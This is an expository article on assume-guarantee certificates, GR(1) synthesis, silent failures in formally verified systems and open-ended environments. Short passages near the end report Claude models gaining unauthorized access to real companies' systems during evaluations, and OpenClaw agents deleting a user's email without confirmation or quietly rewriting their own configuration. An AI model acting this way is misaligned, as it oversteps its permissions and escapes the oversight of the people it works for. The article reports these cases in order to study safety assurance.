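# Assume-guarantee certificates in open-ended environments

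## Guarantees about reactive systems and the assumptions they rest on

An assume-guarantee certificate is a checkable proof that a system will behave in a stated way as long as its environment behaves in a stated way. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits mathematically. The assumption about the environment is the weak point, because the proof cannot ensure that it holds. An open-ended environment keeps producing situations the designer did not foresee, and some of them may well violate the assumption. How much of the guarantee still holds then, and whether anyone notices the violation, depends a good deal on how the designer stated the assumption and the guarantee.

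### Reactive systems, traces and properties

A reactive system keeps receiving inputs and producing outputs for as long as it runs. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (Filippidis and Murray, 2015) gives the example of a computer that controls a nuclear reactor. Many other programs take an input, compute a result and stop, and they are correct if the result has the right relation to the input. A reactive system has no final result, so its correctness can't be defined this way. The system's environment is whatever supplies its inputs, including people and other programs.

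The correctness of a reactive system depends on the whole history of a run. This history is usually recorded as a trace, which lists the basic statements (such as "client 0 is requesting") that are true at each discrete time step. Traces are infinite because the system is not meant to stop. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

The standard notation for such properties is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the completeness of compositional reasoning methods*, trace the use of temporal logic for reactive systems to a 1977 article by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Three operators are enough for most purposes:

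- □p, "always p": p is true at this step and at every later one.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true at this step or at some later one.
- ○p, "next p": p is true at the following step.

(Many papers write G, F and X instead, but the symbols above leave the letter G free for "guarantee".) The operators can be combined. □◇p means that at every step p is true now or will be true later, so p is true infinitely often, while ◇□p means that from some step onwards p is always true.

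The two basic kinds of property are safety, informally "nothing bad ever happens", and liveness, informally "something good eventually happens". Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both precisely in *Defining Liveness*. P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P. Mutual exclusion is a safety property because if two processes are ever in their critical sections together, the violation happens at a definite step. Guaranteed service is a liveness property because however long a client has waited, service may still come at the next step.

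An observer watching a run can detect a safety violation but never a liveness violation. Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. For example, an observer can detect a violation of "every request gets service within ten steps" once a request has waited ten steps without service.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those in S but outside P. Then L is a liveness property, and the intersection of S and L is P. For example, "p holds until q" splits into "p does not fail before q happens" and "q eventually happens". Any assumption about an environment therefore divides into a part that a finite run can refute and a part that no finite run can refute, though either part may be trivial.

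### Contracts

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption about the environment and G is the guarantee. A system meets the contract if all its traces that satisfy A also satisfy G. Equivalently, every trace satisfies the implication A → G. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) compare a contract to a component's datasheet, which lists operating conditions and the performance a buyer may expect under them.

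The system only has to satisfy the implication from assumption to guarantee, but it is useful to keep the two as a pair because the implication alone does not record which part is the assumption. Filippidis (2019), in *Decomposing formal specifications into assume-guarantee contracts for hierarchical system design*, gives the example of formulas of the form □◇a → ◇□b. This is logically equivalent to □◇¬b → ◇□¬a, so a reader who has only the formula cannot tell whether the designer was assuming something about a or about b. With the pair, the reader can tell which was assumed, and therefore which party is at fault when a run goes wrong.

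This way of reasoning grew out of proofs about programs that stop, which used a precondition and a postcondition. As Filippidis recounts, Francez and Pnueli extended it to programs that run in cycles, Misra and Chandy developed a version for safety properties of distributed systems, and Lamport and Pnueli then expressed it in temporal logic, with Pnueli's version appearing in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985). The number of states of a system generally grows exponentially with the number of processes running in parallel (Grumberg and Long, 1994), so verifiers wanted to check one component at a time, which required assumptions about the rest. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) took up reactive synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs a system from its LTL specification instead of checking a finished one. Two earlier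 attempts at synthesis from temporal logic had overlooked that the environment must be treated as an adversary, meaning that the system must cope with whatever inputs arrive.

Compositional proofs risk circular reasoning because each component is part of the others' environments, as Abadi and Lamport observe in *Composing Specifications*. Filippidis gives an example in which Alice promises to do *a* at some time after she sees *b*, and Bob promises to do *b* at some time after he sees *a*. If neither ever acts, both have kept their promises, but *a* and *b* never happen. So when two contracts each assume the liveness property that the other guarantees, both can be satisfied without either property holding.

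Designers usually cannot avoid making assumptions about the environment. Abadi and Lamport argue in *Open Systems in TLA* that a sufficiently hostile environment will defeat any system. For example, a circuit may expect each input line to carry a 0 or a 1. If a line instead carries a voltage level of 1/2, the output may fall outside the intended range, however good the circuit is. In synthesis, a specification is realizable if some system satisfies it for every possible sequence of inputs, and many reasonable-looking specifications are unrealizable without an added assumption.

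### The two-client arbiter

A very small case is enough to show this, and it comes from Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. Two clients share a resource, and an arbiter decides who gets it. At each step the requests r₀ and r₁ arrive, and the arbiter then sets the grants g₀ and g₁. It must grant every request at once and must never grant both clients together:

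G = □[(r₀ → g₀) ∧ (r₁ → g₁) ∧ ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁)]

The assumption is that the clients never request together:

A = □¬(r₀ ∧ r₁)

Both are safety properties. Since G relates only the requests and grants of a single step, one can simply list the cases.

| Requests in the step | Grants that satisfy the guarantee |
|---|---|
| none | none, g₀ alone, or g₁ alone |
| r₀ only | g₀ alone |
| r₁ only | g₁ alone |
| r₀ and r₁ | no combination |

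No controller can meet G without the assumption. If both clients request at the first step, the first clause of G requires g₀, the second requires g₁, and the third forbids having both, so all four settings of the two outputs violate some clause. Under A, the two requests never coincide, so a controller that copies each request to the corresponding grant meets the contract (A, G).

The assumption in this example is also the weakest that will do. Any condition on the inputs that let through even one double request would let through a trace on which G fails. But how much a designer must assume depends on how much the guarantee contains. Relax "at once" to "now or at the next step":

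□[(r₀ → (g₀ ∨ ○g₀)) ∧ (r₁ → (g₁ ∨ ○g₁)) ∧ ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁)]

An arbiter that alternates between g₀ and g₁, ignoring the requests, now satisfies the specification against every environment. The assumption was needed to avoid one step of delay. Dropping it seems better when a designer can accept that delay, but for many real specifications, such a small relaxation would not remove the need for an assumption.

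### GR(1)

Nobody needs an algorithm to build the arbiter. For larger specifications the cost of synthesis becomes the obstacle: deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is realizable takes, in the worst case, time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar (2005), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, and then Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in a longer paper of the same title, identified a fragment that is much cheaper and still expresses many practical designs. Its name is generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), and its formulas have the shape of a contract:

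(initₑ ∧ □invₑ ∧ □◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (initₛ ∧ □invₛ ∧ □◇b₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇bₙ)

The left side is the assumption and the right side is the guarantee. Each has three parts: a condition on the starting state, an invariant that must hold at every step (and may use ○ to constrain the move to the next step), and a list of conditions that must hold infinitely often. The arbiter uses only the invariant part.

The emergency-braking example of Narter and colleagues uses all three. Its supervisor assumes that the car starts 20 to 30 metres from the obstacle. It assumes that an "urgent" signal is on whenever the distance is 10 metres or less, and a "warning" signal whenever it is between 10 and 15 metres. It also assumes that the road is clear, with neither signal on, infinitely often. In return it guarantees, among other things, that it commands a stop after an urgent signal and that it puts the car in its moving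 mode infinitely often. The case study they built on had assumed only that each signal separately is off infinitely often. Narter and colleagues strengthened that assumption because it allowed the two signals to alternate forever, so that the car would never move.

The synthesis algorithm treats the problem as a game between system and environment. For each goal b₁ to bₙ, it computes the set of states from which the system can ensure, whatever the inputs, that the run either reaches the goal in finitely many steps or stays forever in states where one of the environment's conditions a₁ to aₘ is false. After reaching a goal, the controller turns to the next, returning to b₁ after bₙ. Therefore, in every run where the environment respects its starting condition and its invariant, either the system reaches all its goals infinitely often or some liveness assumption fails.

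With N states, the computation takes on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. GR(1) synthesis is therefore polynomial in N, but N doubles with every Boolean variable in the specification, so the number of steps is still exponential in the size of the formula. Full LTL synthesis is doubly exponential. GR(1) synthesis was efficient enough for Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues to synthesize an arbiter for an industrial bus standard, a hardware specification of modest but realistic size.

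If the arrow from assumptions to guarantees is read as plain implication, a system can satisfy the specification by making the assumptions false. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues describe an environment that must keep a signal x on and make x equal to the system's output y infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and also switch y off infinitely often, but it cannot do both while x stays on. A controller that always sets y to the opposite of x still satisfies the implication. It breaks its own invariant at every step, but it also stops the environment from ever fulfilling its liveness condition, so the assumption is false and the implication true. GR(1) synthesis therefore normally uses a strict reading, under which the system must keep its invariant for as long as the environment has kept its own. Under that reading the specification is unrealizable, so the designer learns that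 something is wrong with it.

### From the model to the deployed system

Every proof so far has been about a model. The table above describes an arbiter, and no one can plug a client into it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (physical machinery under the control of software), give a formula for the missing step:

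(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G), where u = (w, e, m, x)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The designer works with two of the four components, the model m and the artifacts x used offline in design or verification, such as training data, calibration logs or pre-trained neural networks. The other two are the real system w and the conditions e it meets in operation, from lighting and network latency to the behaviour of people.

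Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, a property of the model and its artifacts that a theorem prover or model checker can prove without reference to any physical device. G is the operational guarantee, a claim about the real system in its real environment that observation could refute. The assumption A links the two guarantees, so it ranges over all four components. The formula establishes G only if both Ĝ and A hold.

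For the arbiter, m is the rule "copy each request to its grant", and x might be a log of past traffic from which the designer concluded that the clients never collide. The chip is w, and the requests that the two clients actually send are e. Ĝ is the result proved above, that every trace of the rule that satisfies □¬(r₀ ∧ r₁) satisfies the guarantee. Applying this result to the chip requires a linking assumption that covers more than the contract's A, which states only that the clients never request together. The chip must also compute the rule correctly and set its outputs within the step, and its input lines must carry a clean 0 or 1, not an intermediate level like the 1/2 in the earlier circuit. These additional conditions are easy to leave unwritten.

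Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable. That excludes statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which rule nothing out, so nothing would clearly count as a violation. The assumption of "no distribution shift" qualifies and involves all four components. It states that the observations w produces in e follow the same statistical distribution as the data x with which the designer trained and calibrated m. Some run-time monitors rely on this assumption. They use conformal prediction, which turns calibration data into error bounds with a stated level of confidence. Statistical tests can detect a shift in the distribution. After a shift, the stated confidence is no longer reliable, even though the calculation from m and x is correct.

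## What a guarantee says when its assumption is false

A system meets a contract (A, G) if all its traces satisfy A → G. An implication is vacuously true whenever its left side is false, so every trace that violates A satisfies A → G, whether or not G holds. A proof of the contract therefore puts no limit on the system's behaviour once the environment has broken the assumption.

### After the first violation

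If A is a safety property, any violation occurs at a definite step, after which every continuation of the run satisfies A → G and the guarantee no longer constrains the system. Until then, the controller normally has to keep to G, because the environment might respect A for the rest of the run. If A is a liveness property, there is no such step, so the controller normally has to keep working towards G throughout the run.

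The two-client arbiter has a safety assumption that the clients never request together. Suppose they violate it only at step 2. The table compares the grants of three controllers over the first four steps.

| Step | Requests | Controller that copies every request | Controller that serves only client 0 in a collision | Controller that stops after a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₀ | g₀ | g₀ | g₀ |
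| 2 | r₀ and r₁ | g₀ and g₁ | g₀ | none |
| 3 | r₁ | g₁ | g₁ | none |
| 4 | r₀ | g₀ | g₀ | none |

All of these controllers meet the contract, so the same certificate could accompany any of them. No combination of grants satisfies G at step 2, so every controller must violate it there. The copying controller breaks mutual exclusion for one step, and the controller that favours client 0 leaves one request unserved. But the stopping controller ignores every request from step 2 onwards, although it could satisfy G from step 3 by copying again. A controller that granted both clients at every step after the collision would also meet the contract.

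Nothing in the specification steers a synthesis algorithm away from the worse controllers. Bloem and colleagues, whose work is the source of the arbiter example, point out that an algorithm that also tries to keep the circuit small may exploit this freedom. They present the standard view of a specification as a table that assigns a number to each of the four possible outcomes of a run. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

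| | Assumption false | Assumption true |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee false | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantee true | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm only has to avoid the 0. In the left column, where the assumption is false, satisfying the guarantee scores no higher than violating it. Changing both entries in the bottom row to 2 would reward the algorithm for satisfying the guarantee even after the assumption is violated. Research on robust and resilient synthesis develops versions of this idea.

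In their air-traffic example, a flight-control system must work correctly as long as no more than 100 planes arrive at once. With more planes, the specification may be unrealizable, for instance because no controller could meet all the timing constraints. When the 101st plane arrives, the implication is true for the rest of the run under the standard rating, so the synthesized system may stop serving any plane at all. It would be much better to ignore the 101st plane or respond to all the planes a bit more slowly. If the system has the resources to handle these particular 101 planes, it need not reduce service. Bloem and colleagues add that the system might cope with far more than 100 planes if they do not all signal an emergency at once.

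An assumption can be much stronger than a particular run requires. Every violation does some harm in the arbiter, whereas many violations in the air-traffic case need not do any. The certificate doesn't rule out a total loss of service in those runs either.

### Four goals for a synthesized system

Some violations are to be expected. Bloem and colleagues have in mind systems in which synthesized components work alongside handwritten programs, physical machinery and human operators, and they advise scepticism about any assumption on the machinery or the operators. Even a perfect implementation can suffer "soft errors", in which an outside influence such as radiation corrupts a stored value. They propose four goals for a synthesized system:

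- "Be Correct!": satisfy the guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions.
- "Don't be Lazy!": satisfy the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions are false.
- "Never Give Up!": if no controller can satisfy the guarantees for every behaviour of the environment, satisfy them when the environment's actual behaviour allows it.
- "Cooperate!": where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

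A lazy system fails to satisfy a guarantee it could have enforced, as when the flight-control system drops 101 planes it had the resources to handle. A system that gives up couldn't have enforced the guarantee, but might have satisfied it with luck. For example, a system cannot enforce the specification □◇(o ∧ ○i), where o is an output and i an input, because it has no control over i. But if it keeps o on as often as possible, the specification will hold whenever i is on often enough. If it keeps o off, the specification is certain to fail.

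Standard synthesis meets only the requirement "Be Correct!". It permits laziness, as the left column of the table shows. It gives up when a specification is unrealizable, reporting this and returning no controller. It also permits a system to cause the violation of the assumption. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) describes a flight stabilizer that could meet its specification by adding forces that lead the pilot to break the assumption.

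The 2014 paper compares eleven approaches to synthesis, none of which meets all four goals. The 2015 paper presents a method and claims that it addresses all four. The resulting controller always aims for the most cooperative outcome still within reach. Computing it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as ordinary LTL synthesis does. But even if a controller behaves very well after the assumption is violated, its certificate, a proof of A → G, gives a user no grounds for relying on that behaviour.

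### The stricter reading in GR(1)

Under the strict reading that GR(1) synthesis normally uses, a system may not be the first to break an invariant. One of the examples of Bloem and colleagues shows both what this achieves and where it stops. Let r be a request and g a grant:

(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g)

The operator W, "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. The assumption is that requests arrive infinitely often and no client repeats a request before a grant. The guarantee is that a grant follows every request at the next step.

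A system that never grants a request satisfies the plain implication. After the first request, the environment can either repeat it, which breaks the rule against repetition, or stay silent forever, which breaks the promise of infinitely many requests. Either way, the assumption is false. The strict reading excludes this system because the system breaks its own invariant one step after the first request, when the environment has not yet broken any invariant.

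If we weaken the guarantee to □(r → ◇g), a grant only has to come eventually. The system that never grants anything becomes acceptable again, even under the strict reading. The new guarantee is a liveness property, so there is no step at which the system is the first to break a rule.

The strict reading also has an advantage when only a liveness assumption fails. In the emergency-braking example, suppose the road never becomes clear again. The supervisor may then miss its goal of putting the car in moving mode infinitely often, but it must still command a stop after an urgent signal, because the environment has kept its invariants. But if a sensor fault leaves the urgent signal off just once when the car is 8 metres from the obstacle, the environment has broken an invariant. The strict reading then requires nothing more of the supervisor for the rest of the run, not even a response to later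 urgent signals that are accurate.

The strict reading makes no difference for the two-client arbiter, because the collision breaks the environment's invariant and leaves all the controllers in the table acceptable. The strict reading does little for any system whose environment breaks an invariant without the system causing it to.

### Silent failure

A silent failure is the loss of a guarantee after an assumption is violated, with no signal that the certificate has stopped applying. It is easy to confuse with other ways a verified system can fail its users. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports examples of several, found in three research systems whose developers had machine-checked proofs of correctness. Each system was distributed across several servers that kept copies of the same data.

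One of them, Verdi, could fail silently when recovering from a crash. A Verdi server periodically saved a snapshot of its state to disk and logged the operations since the last snapshot. After a crash, it rebuilt its state from both. If it could not open the snapshot file, it proceeded as if no snapshot existed. But opening a file can also fail for a temporary reason, such as too many open files. The server then ignored a valid snapshot, and in a test it answered clients as if the operations before the crash had never happened. The proof assumed that the recovery code restored the state correctly, but did not cover that code.

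The same recovery code also produced a violation that people could notice. It assumed that every entry in the log was complete, but a crash during a write can leave an incomplete entry on disk. When this happened, the server crashed again each time it tried to recover. An outage is serious, but unlike the snapshot violation, which nobody would have noticed, it alerts the administrator. The administrator can then delete the incomplete entry and restart the server without losing data, assuming the rest of the server works correctly.

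If there is an error in the proof or in how it was checked, the certificate was never valid. IronFleet, another of the three systems, came with a build tool that ran the verifier on each file but read only the first message of its output. It therefore missed a later message that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, the tool accepted any program as verified, including programs that asserted "false". Designers can catch such an error before deployment by giving the tool a program that should fail verification. That test would not have exposed Verdi's snapshot problem, which depended on what the operating system did at run time.

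Even when the proof is sound and the assumption is true, the guaranteed property may not be the one that users need. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request exactly once. The server had code to discard duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the server still passed verification. The developers had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. Their understanding of linearizability, the consistency property in the specification, did not include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the source code to clarify this. A user who expected exactly-once execution would have been relying on a property that nobody had proved for any environment.

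### What designers assume

A designer can check for violations of an assumption only if someone has identified it. The survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of which assumptions researchers on cyber-physical systems state. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers dating from 2014 to 2024. Of these papers, 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which concerns checking and correcting systems while they run.

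They used grounded theory, a qualitative research method that derives its categories from the material. They first marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and any statement about what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". They then developed 14 tags for assumptions and 9 for guarantees, and grouped the assumption tags into four broad categories. They coded 10% to 20% of the material twice to check consistency.

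A statement could receive several tags, so the percentages are shares of tag uses (637 for assumptions and 496 for guarantees), not of statements or papers.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of assumption tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling, all tags together | 53.8% |
| System abstraction (part of modelling) | 35.5% |
| Validity of the model (part of modelling) | 14.3% |
| Environment and other agents | 7.1% |
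| Sensing and perception together | 8.5% |
| Sensing alone | under 6% |
| Human behaviour | under 6% |

Most of the assumptions these papers state concern the model and its fit to the system. Far fewer concern what the system will meet in operation. Perception assumptions appeared less often with safety guarantees than with guarantees of feasibility or performance, although a missed obstacle is an obvious safety risk. Li and colleagues cite a better example, a safety proof by Yang and Ozay (2021) that can require at most k missing measurements in any window of m. A program could count missing measurements during operation and detect when that assumption fails.

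Many of the safety and robustness guarantees hold only if the system starts within a declared set of states. If the environment violates the assumption and then begins to behave as assumed again, a designer may want to treat the current state as a new starting state. The guarantee covers this only if the current state is in the declared set.

Safety accounts for 27% of the guarantee tags. Resilience, which Li and colleagues define as recovering from faults and degrading gracefully, accounts for 4%, or about 20 of the 496. Robustness accounts for 11%, but it means that a guarantee holds under bounded uncertainty and disturbances, and the bound is itself an assumption. So papers in this sample seldom guarantee anything about what happens after a fault, and a robustness result may not cover a disturbance larger than its bound.

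These figures come from a sample of publications and may be a poor guide to engineering practice. Li and colleagues searched with fixed keywords and required explicit guarantees, which probably over-represents modelling and under-represents perception and case studies of deployed systems. They excluded research on human interaction with such systems, which partly explains the low figure for human behaviour. They also warn that they may have tagged some assumptions about sensors or neural networks as "system abstraction". Page limits may also have led authors to leave out assumptions, and an assumption missing from a paper may still appear in an engineer's documentation.

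### What breaks in verified systems

The survey deals with what authors write down, whereas Fonseca and colleagues looked for what actually goes wrong. They studied three systems by reading code and documentation and running tests that, for example, duplicated network packets or made system calls fail. Verdi implemented Raft and IronFleet implemented MultiPaxos, protocols that make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar was a data store that aimed to let clients see an effect only if they could also see its cause.

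They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but none of the 16 bugs they found was in the implementation of the distributed protocols.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 |
| Shim layer (the code connecting verified code to the operating system and network) | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

All 11 bugs in the shim layer came from mismatches between the verified code's assumptions about its environment and how that environment actually behaved. Five involved communication, three involved disk operations, and three involved resource limits such as buffer size.

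Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a client stored a first value and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered a duplicate of the packet with the first value, and a server applied it again. A third client could now read "Reply" but not the "Request" that had prompted it, which Chapar was meant to prevent. The developers responded that causal consistency holds if the communication properties in their formal model hold. That is correct, and it means the assumption still implied the guarantee, even though the network did not satisfy the assumption.

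Another bug involved an easily overlooked assumption that the server would have enough stack memory. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function that overflowed came from verified code, but the verification did not cover its stack use. A short test would not reveal the bug, because it appears only when a server is very far behind.

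Most of these failures were visible. Fonseca and colleagues count 9 of the 11 shim-layer bugs as making servers crash or hang. The other two, the ignored snapshot and the duplicated packet, produced wrong answers while the servers kept running. However, one of the nine left clients with out-of-date results after the loss of a single packet, and such a client may not notice anything wrong. Some of the others in the nine could return incorrect results as well as cause a crash.

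To see whether protocol bugs are common in unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems. Twelve of the 555 bugs in their sample were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, have far more features and users, and were examined differently. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is a good sign for verification. A verified component can violate a proved property only if its code has a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching mistake that hides it, whereas a single mistake is enough in the shim layer.

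The study found only 16 bugs in three systems, so the proportions may not hold for verified software in general. It also concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, and did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. But the developers had confirmed or fixed nearly all the bugs, so few are likely to be false alarms. The faulty interface code was typically a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs relied on, which makes it practical to test. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

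An assumption about the surroundings was also false in a recent AI case, though it involved no formal certificate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems of three organizations during testing. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, describes the testing as misconfigured and says it was supposed to take place in isolated, fictional environments.

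## What makes an environment open-ended, and which assumptions survive it

The verified systems above failed when networks lost packets and crashes left half-written files. These are ordinary events, and a designer with a longer checklist could have allowed for them. An open-ended environment is harder to prepare for because it keeps producing situations that are less and less predictable from past experience.

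### Novelty and learnability

The term "open-endedness" comes from artificial life research, where researchers wanted to explain how biological evolution keeps producing new forms. They still disagree about its meaning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely used definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂ and so on. If the system is an environment, the artifacts are the situations it creates. An observer uses the first t artifacts to build a statistical model that predicts any later one. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the model formed at time t predicts the artifact at time T, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its expected value.

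The system is open-ended for this observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable. Novelty means that, for a model fixed at any time t, there is always a later artifact that it predicts worse:

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that a longer history always improves the prediction of a given artifact:

∀T, ∀t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The conditions are compatible because novelty concerns an observer who has stopped learning and learnability concerns one who continues.

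A toy maze generator satisfies both. Maze number T has T junctions in a row, each with one branch that leads on and one that is a dead end. The generator tosses a coin once for each junction to choose the correct branch, and keeps the result in all later mazes. An observer who has seen t mazes knows the first t correct branches and can only guess the other T − t, so the expected number of wrong guesses is (T − t)/2. After 10 mazes, the observer can expect 5 wrong guesses in maze 20 and 45 in maze 100. After 50 mazes, the expected number for maze 100 falls to 25.

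Open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn the principles behind the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both novel and learnable. The observer also decides which features count by choosing the loss, but must choose it without knowledge of the system. For a certificate, the natural observer is the designer, who writes an assumption from past experience.

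A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. The agent AdA trained on a simulated space of 25 billion task variants, and the novelty of its behaviour began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended.

### Large, random, drifting and adversarial environments

An environment can be very large without being open-ended. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MiniHack, a tool for generating levels based on the computer game NetHack. One sample script draws two rivers of lava, water or ice, places two random monsters and turns 5% of the floor into trees. The script can produce an enormous number of levels, but the elements and their probabilities are fixed. Once an observer has learned them, later levels are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A designer can take the set of all possible levels as the assumption,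 and a proof can in principle cover all of them.

A purely random environment stops being novel. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows uniform noise. An observer can't predict the next picture but soon learns the distribution, and after that the expected loss stays the same.

Anyone who measures only novelty can easily mistake noise for open-endedness. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports on simulated communities of language-model agents that produced artifacts under several conditions. Two conditions had higher rates of novelty, but their artifacts scored only 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of complexity. The highest score, 0.73, came from a condition with a modest share of highly novel artifacts. The paper concludes that the extra novelty came from noisier generation, since the new artifacts did not accumulate or influence later ones.

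In a drifting environment, the distribution changes. Suppose someone keeps switching the noisy television to an arbitrary new channel. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the observer can't predict the next channel from the earlier ones, so the sequence is not learnable. Other kinds of drift are learnable but not novel, such as demand for a service that rises every day and falls every night.

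An adversarial environment chooses its inputs to defeat the system, but it can still be predictable. Two clients who request together at every step defeat the arbiter, yet anyone who watches them for a while can predict their requests. Synthesis already treats the environment as an adversary within the limits of the assumption, so adversarial inputs alone pose no new problem for a certificate. Some adversaries are also open-ended. AlphaGo, a program that improved at Go by playing against itself, kept discovering ways to beat human experts who had studied its earlier play. Its self-play would not be open-ended to an observer who already knew the optimal strategy.

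These differences affect how much a designer gains from studying the past. Under arbitrary drift, the designer gains nothing. In a large or random environment, the designer can eventually learn all there is to know. In an open-ended environment, more study always helps, but if the designer stops, predictions get worse the further they extend into the future.

### Safety judgements that do not last

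Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a safety judgement made at one time may not hold for what an open-ended AI system produces later. Such a system keeps generating artifacts beyond its design specification, so nobody can list all possible failures in advance. They conclude that safety must be a property of the system's whole future output, so evaluation must continue for as long as the system runs.

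Let h(X) ≥ 0 be the harm from an artifact X, and let Mₜ be the observer's predictive model at time t. The estimated risk of a later artifact is

Rₜ(Xₜ′) = E[h(Xₜ′) | Mₜ]

The observer counts the artifact as acceptably safe if this risk is at most some threshold ε. A failure of temporal safety certification is then

∃ t < t′ < t*: Rₜ(Xₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Xₜ*) > ε

So one artifact is acceptably safe in the eyes of the observer at time t, while a still later one exceeds the threshold.

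This formula defines a failure but does not prove that one must occur. Whether any such times exist depends on h, which is not part of the definition of open-endedness. If h counts the moving walls in a maze, the toy generator always has zero risk, even though its mazes never stop being novel. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in a parallel formula for alignment with human values. They say that formula does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a notion of alignment.

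The formula also misses some silent failures, because the observer estimates both risks with the same model Mₜ. If Mₜ wrongly predicts that the later artifact is harmless, Rₜ(Xₜ*) stays below ε and the formula counts no failure, however much harm the artifact does. Comparing the actual harm h(Xₜ*) with ε would detect these failures, but an evaluator could do this only afterwards.

Sheth and colleagues relay two reports about OpenClaw agents as evidence that the concern is practical. One agent began deleting a user's email after it ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask for confirmation. Another set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Both agents departed from the conditions under which a user might have trusted them. But a full memory was enough to cause the email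 incident, so that incident is weak evidence about novelty in particular. Sheth and colleagues themselves describe current agents as showing precursors of open-endedness.

### Must every fixed assumption fail?

A stronger claim is that an open-ended environment must eventually violate every fixed assumption. The argument starts from the premise that less predictable situations always lie ahead, which is true by definition if the environment stays open-ended forever. AdA's environment did not, so a system with a limited working life may never encounter a situation that violates its certificate's assumptions.

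The argument also depends on the false premise that situations which become ever harder to predict must eventually leave any fixed set. The toy mazes are a counterexample. After seeing 10 mazes, the observer has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of guessing every branch of maze 30, and the chance is even smaller for later mazes. Yet every maze stays within the set described by the assumption "walls do not move", because the generator cannot build a moving wall.

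The loss also doesn't have to grow without limit. If the observer measures the fraction of wrong guesses, the expected loss is (T − t)/2T, which satisfies both conditions and is always below one half.

An open-ended environment may never produce a violation that it is capable of producing, so a certificate should not rest on the premise that every possible violation will occur. Hughes and colleagues point out that an open-ended system need not explore its whole problem space. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, because self-play had not prepared the programs for them, although the strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn. For the same reason, a designer should not take a violation's absence from a long and varied test as evidence that it is impossible.

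The definition is arguably too weak, and the mazes may qualify only for that reason. Readings of a room temperature that wanders around 20 degrees, each close to the one before, also satisfy both conditions. Forecasts are slightly worse for times further ahead, and a more recent reading always improves them, although nothing new ever happens in the room. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make a related criticism in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, that an agent can generate novel and learnable policies forever without acquiring any information that improves its performance.

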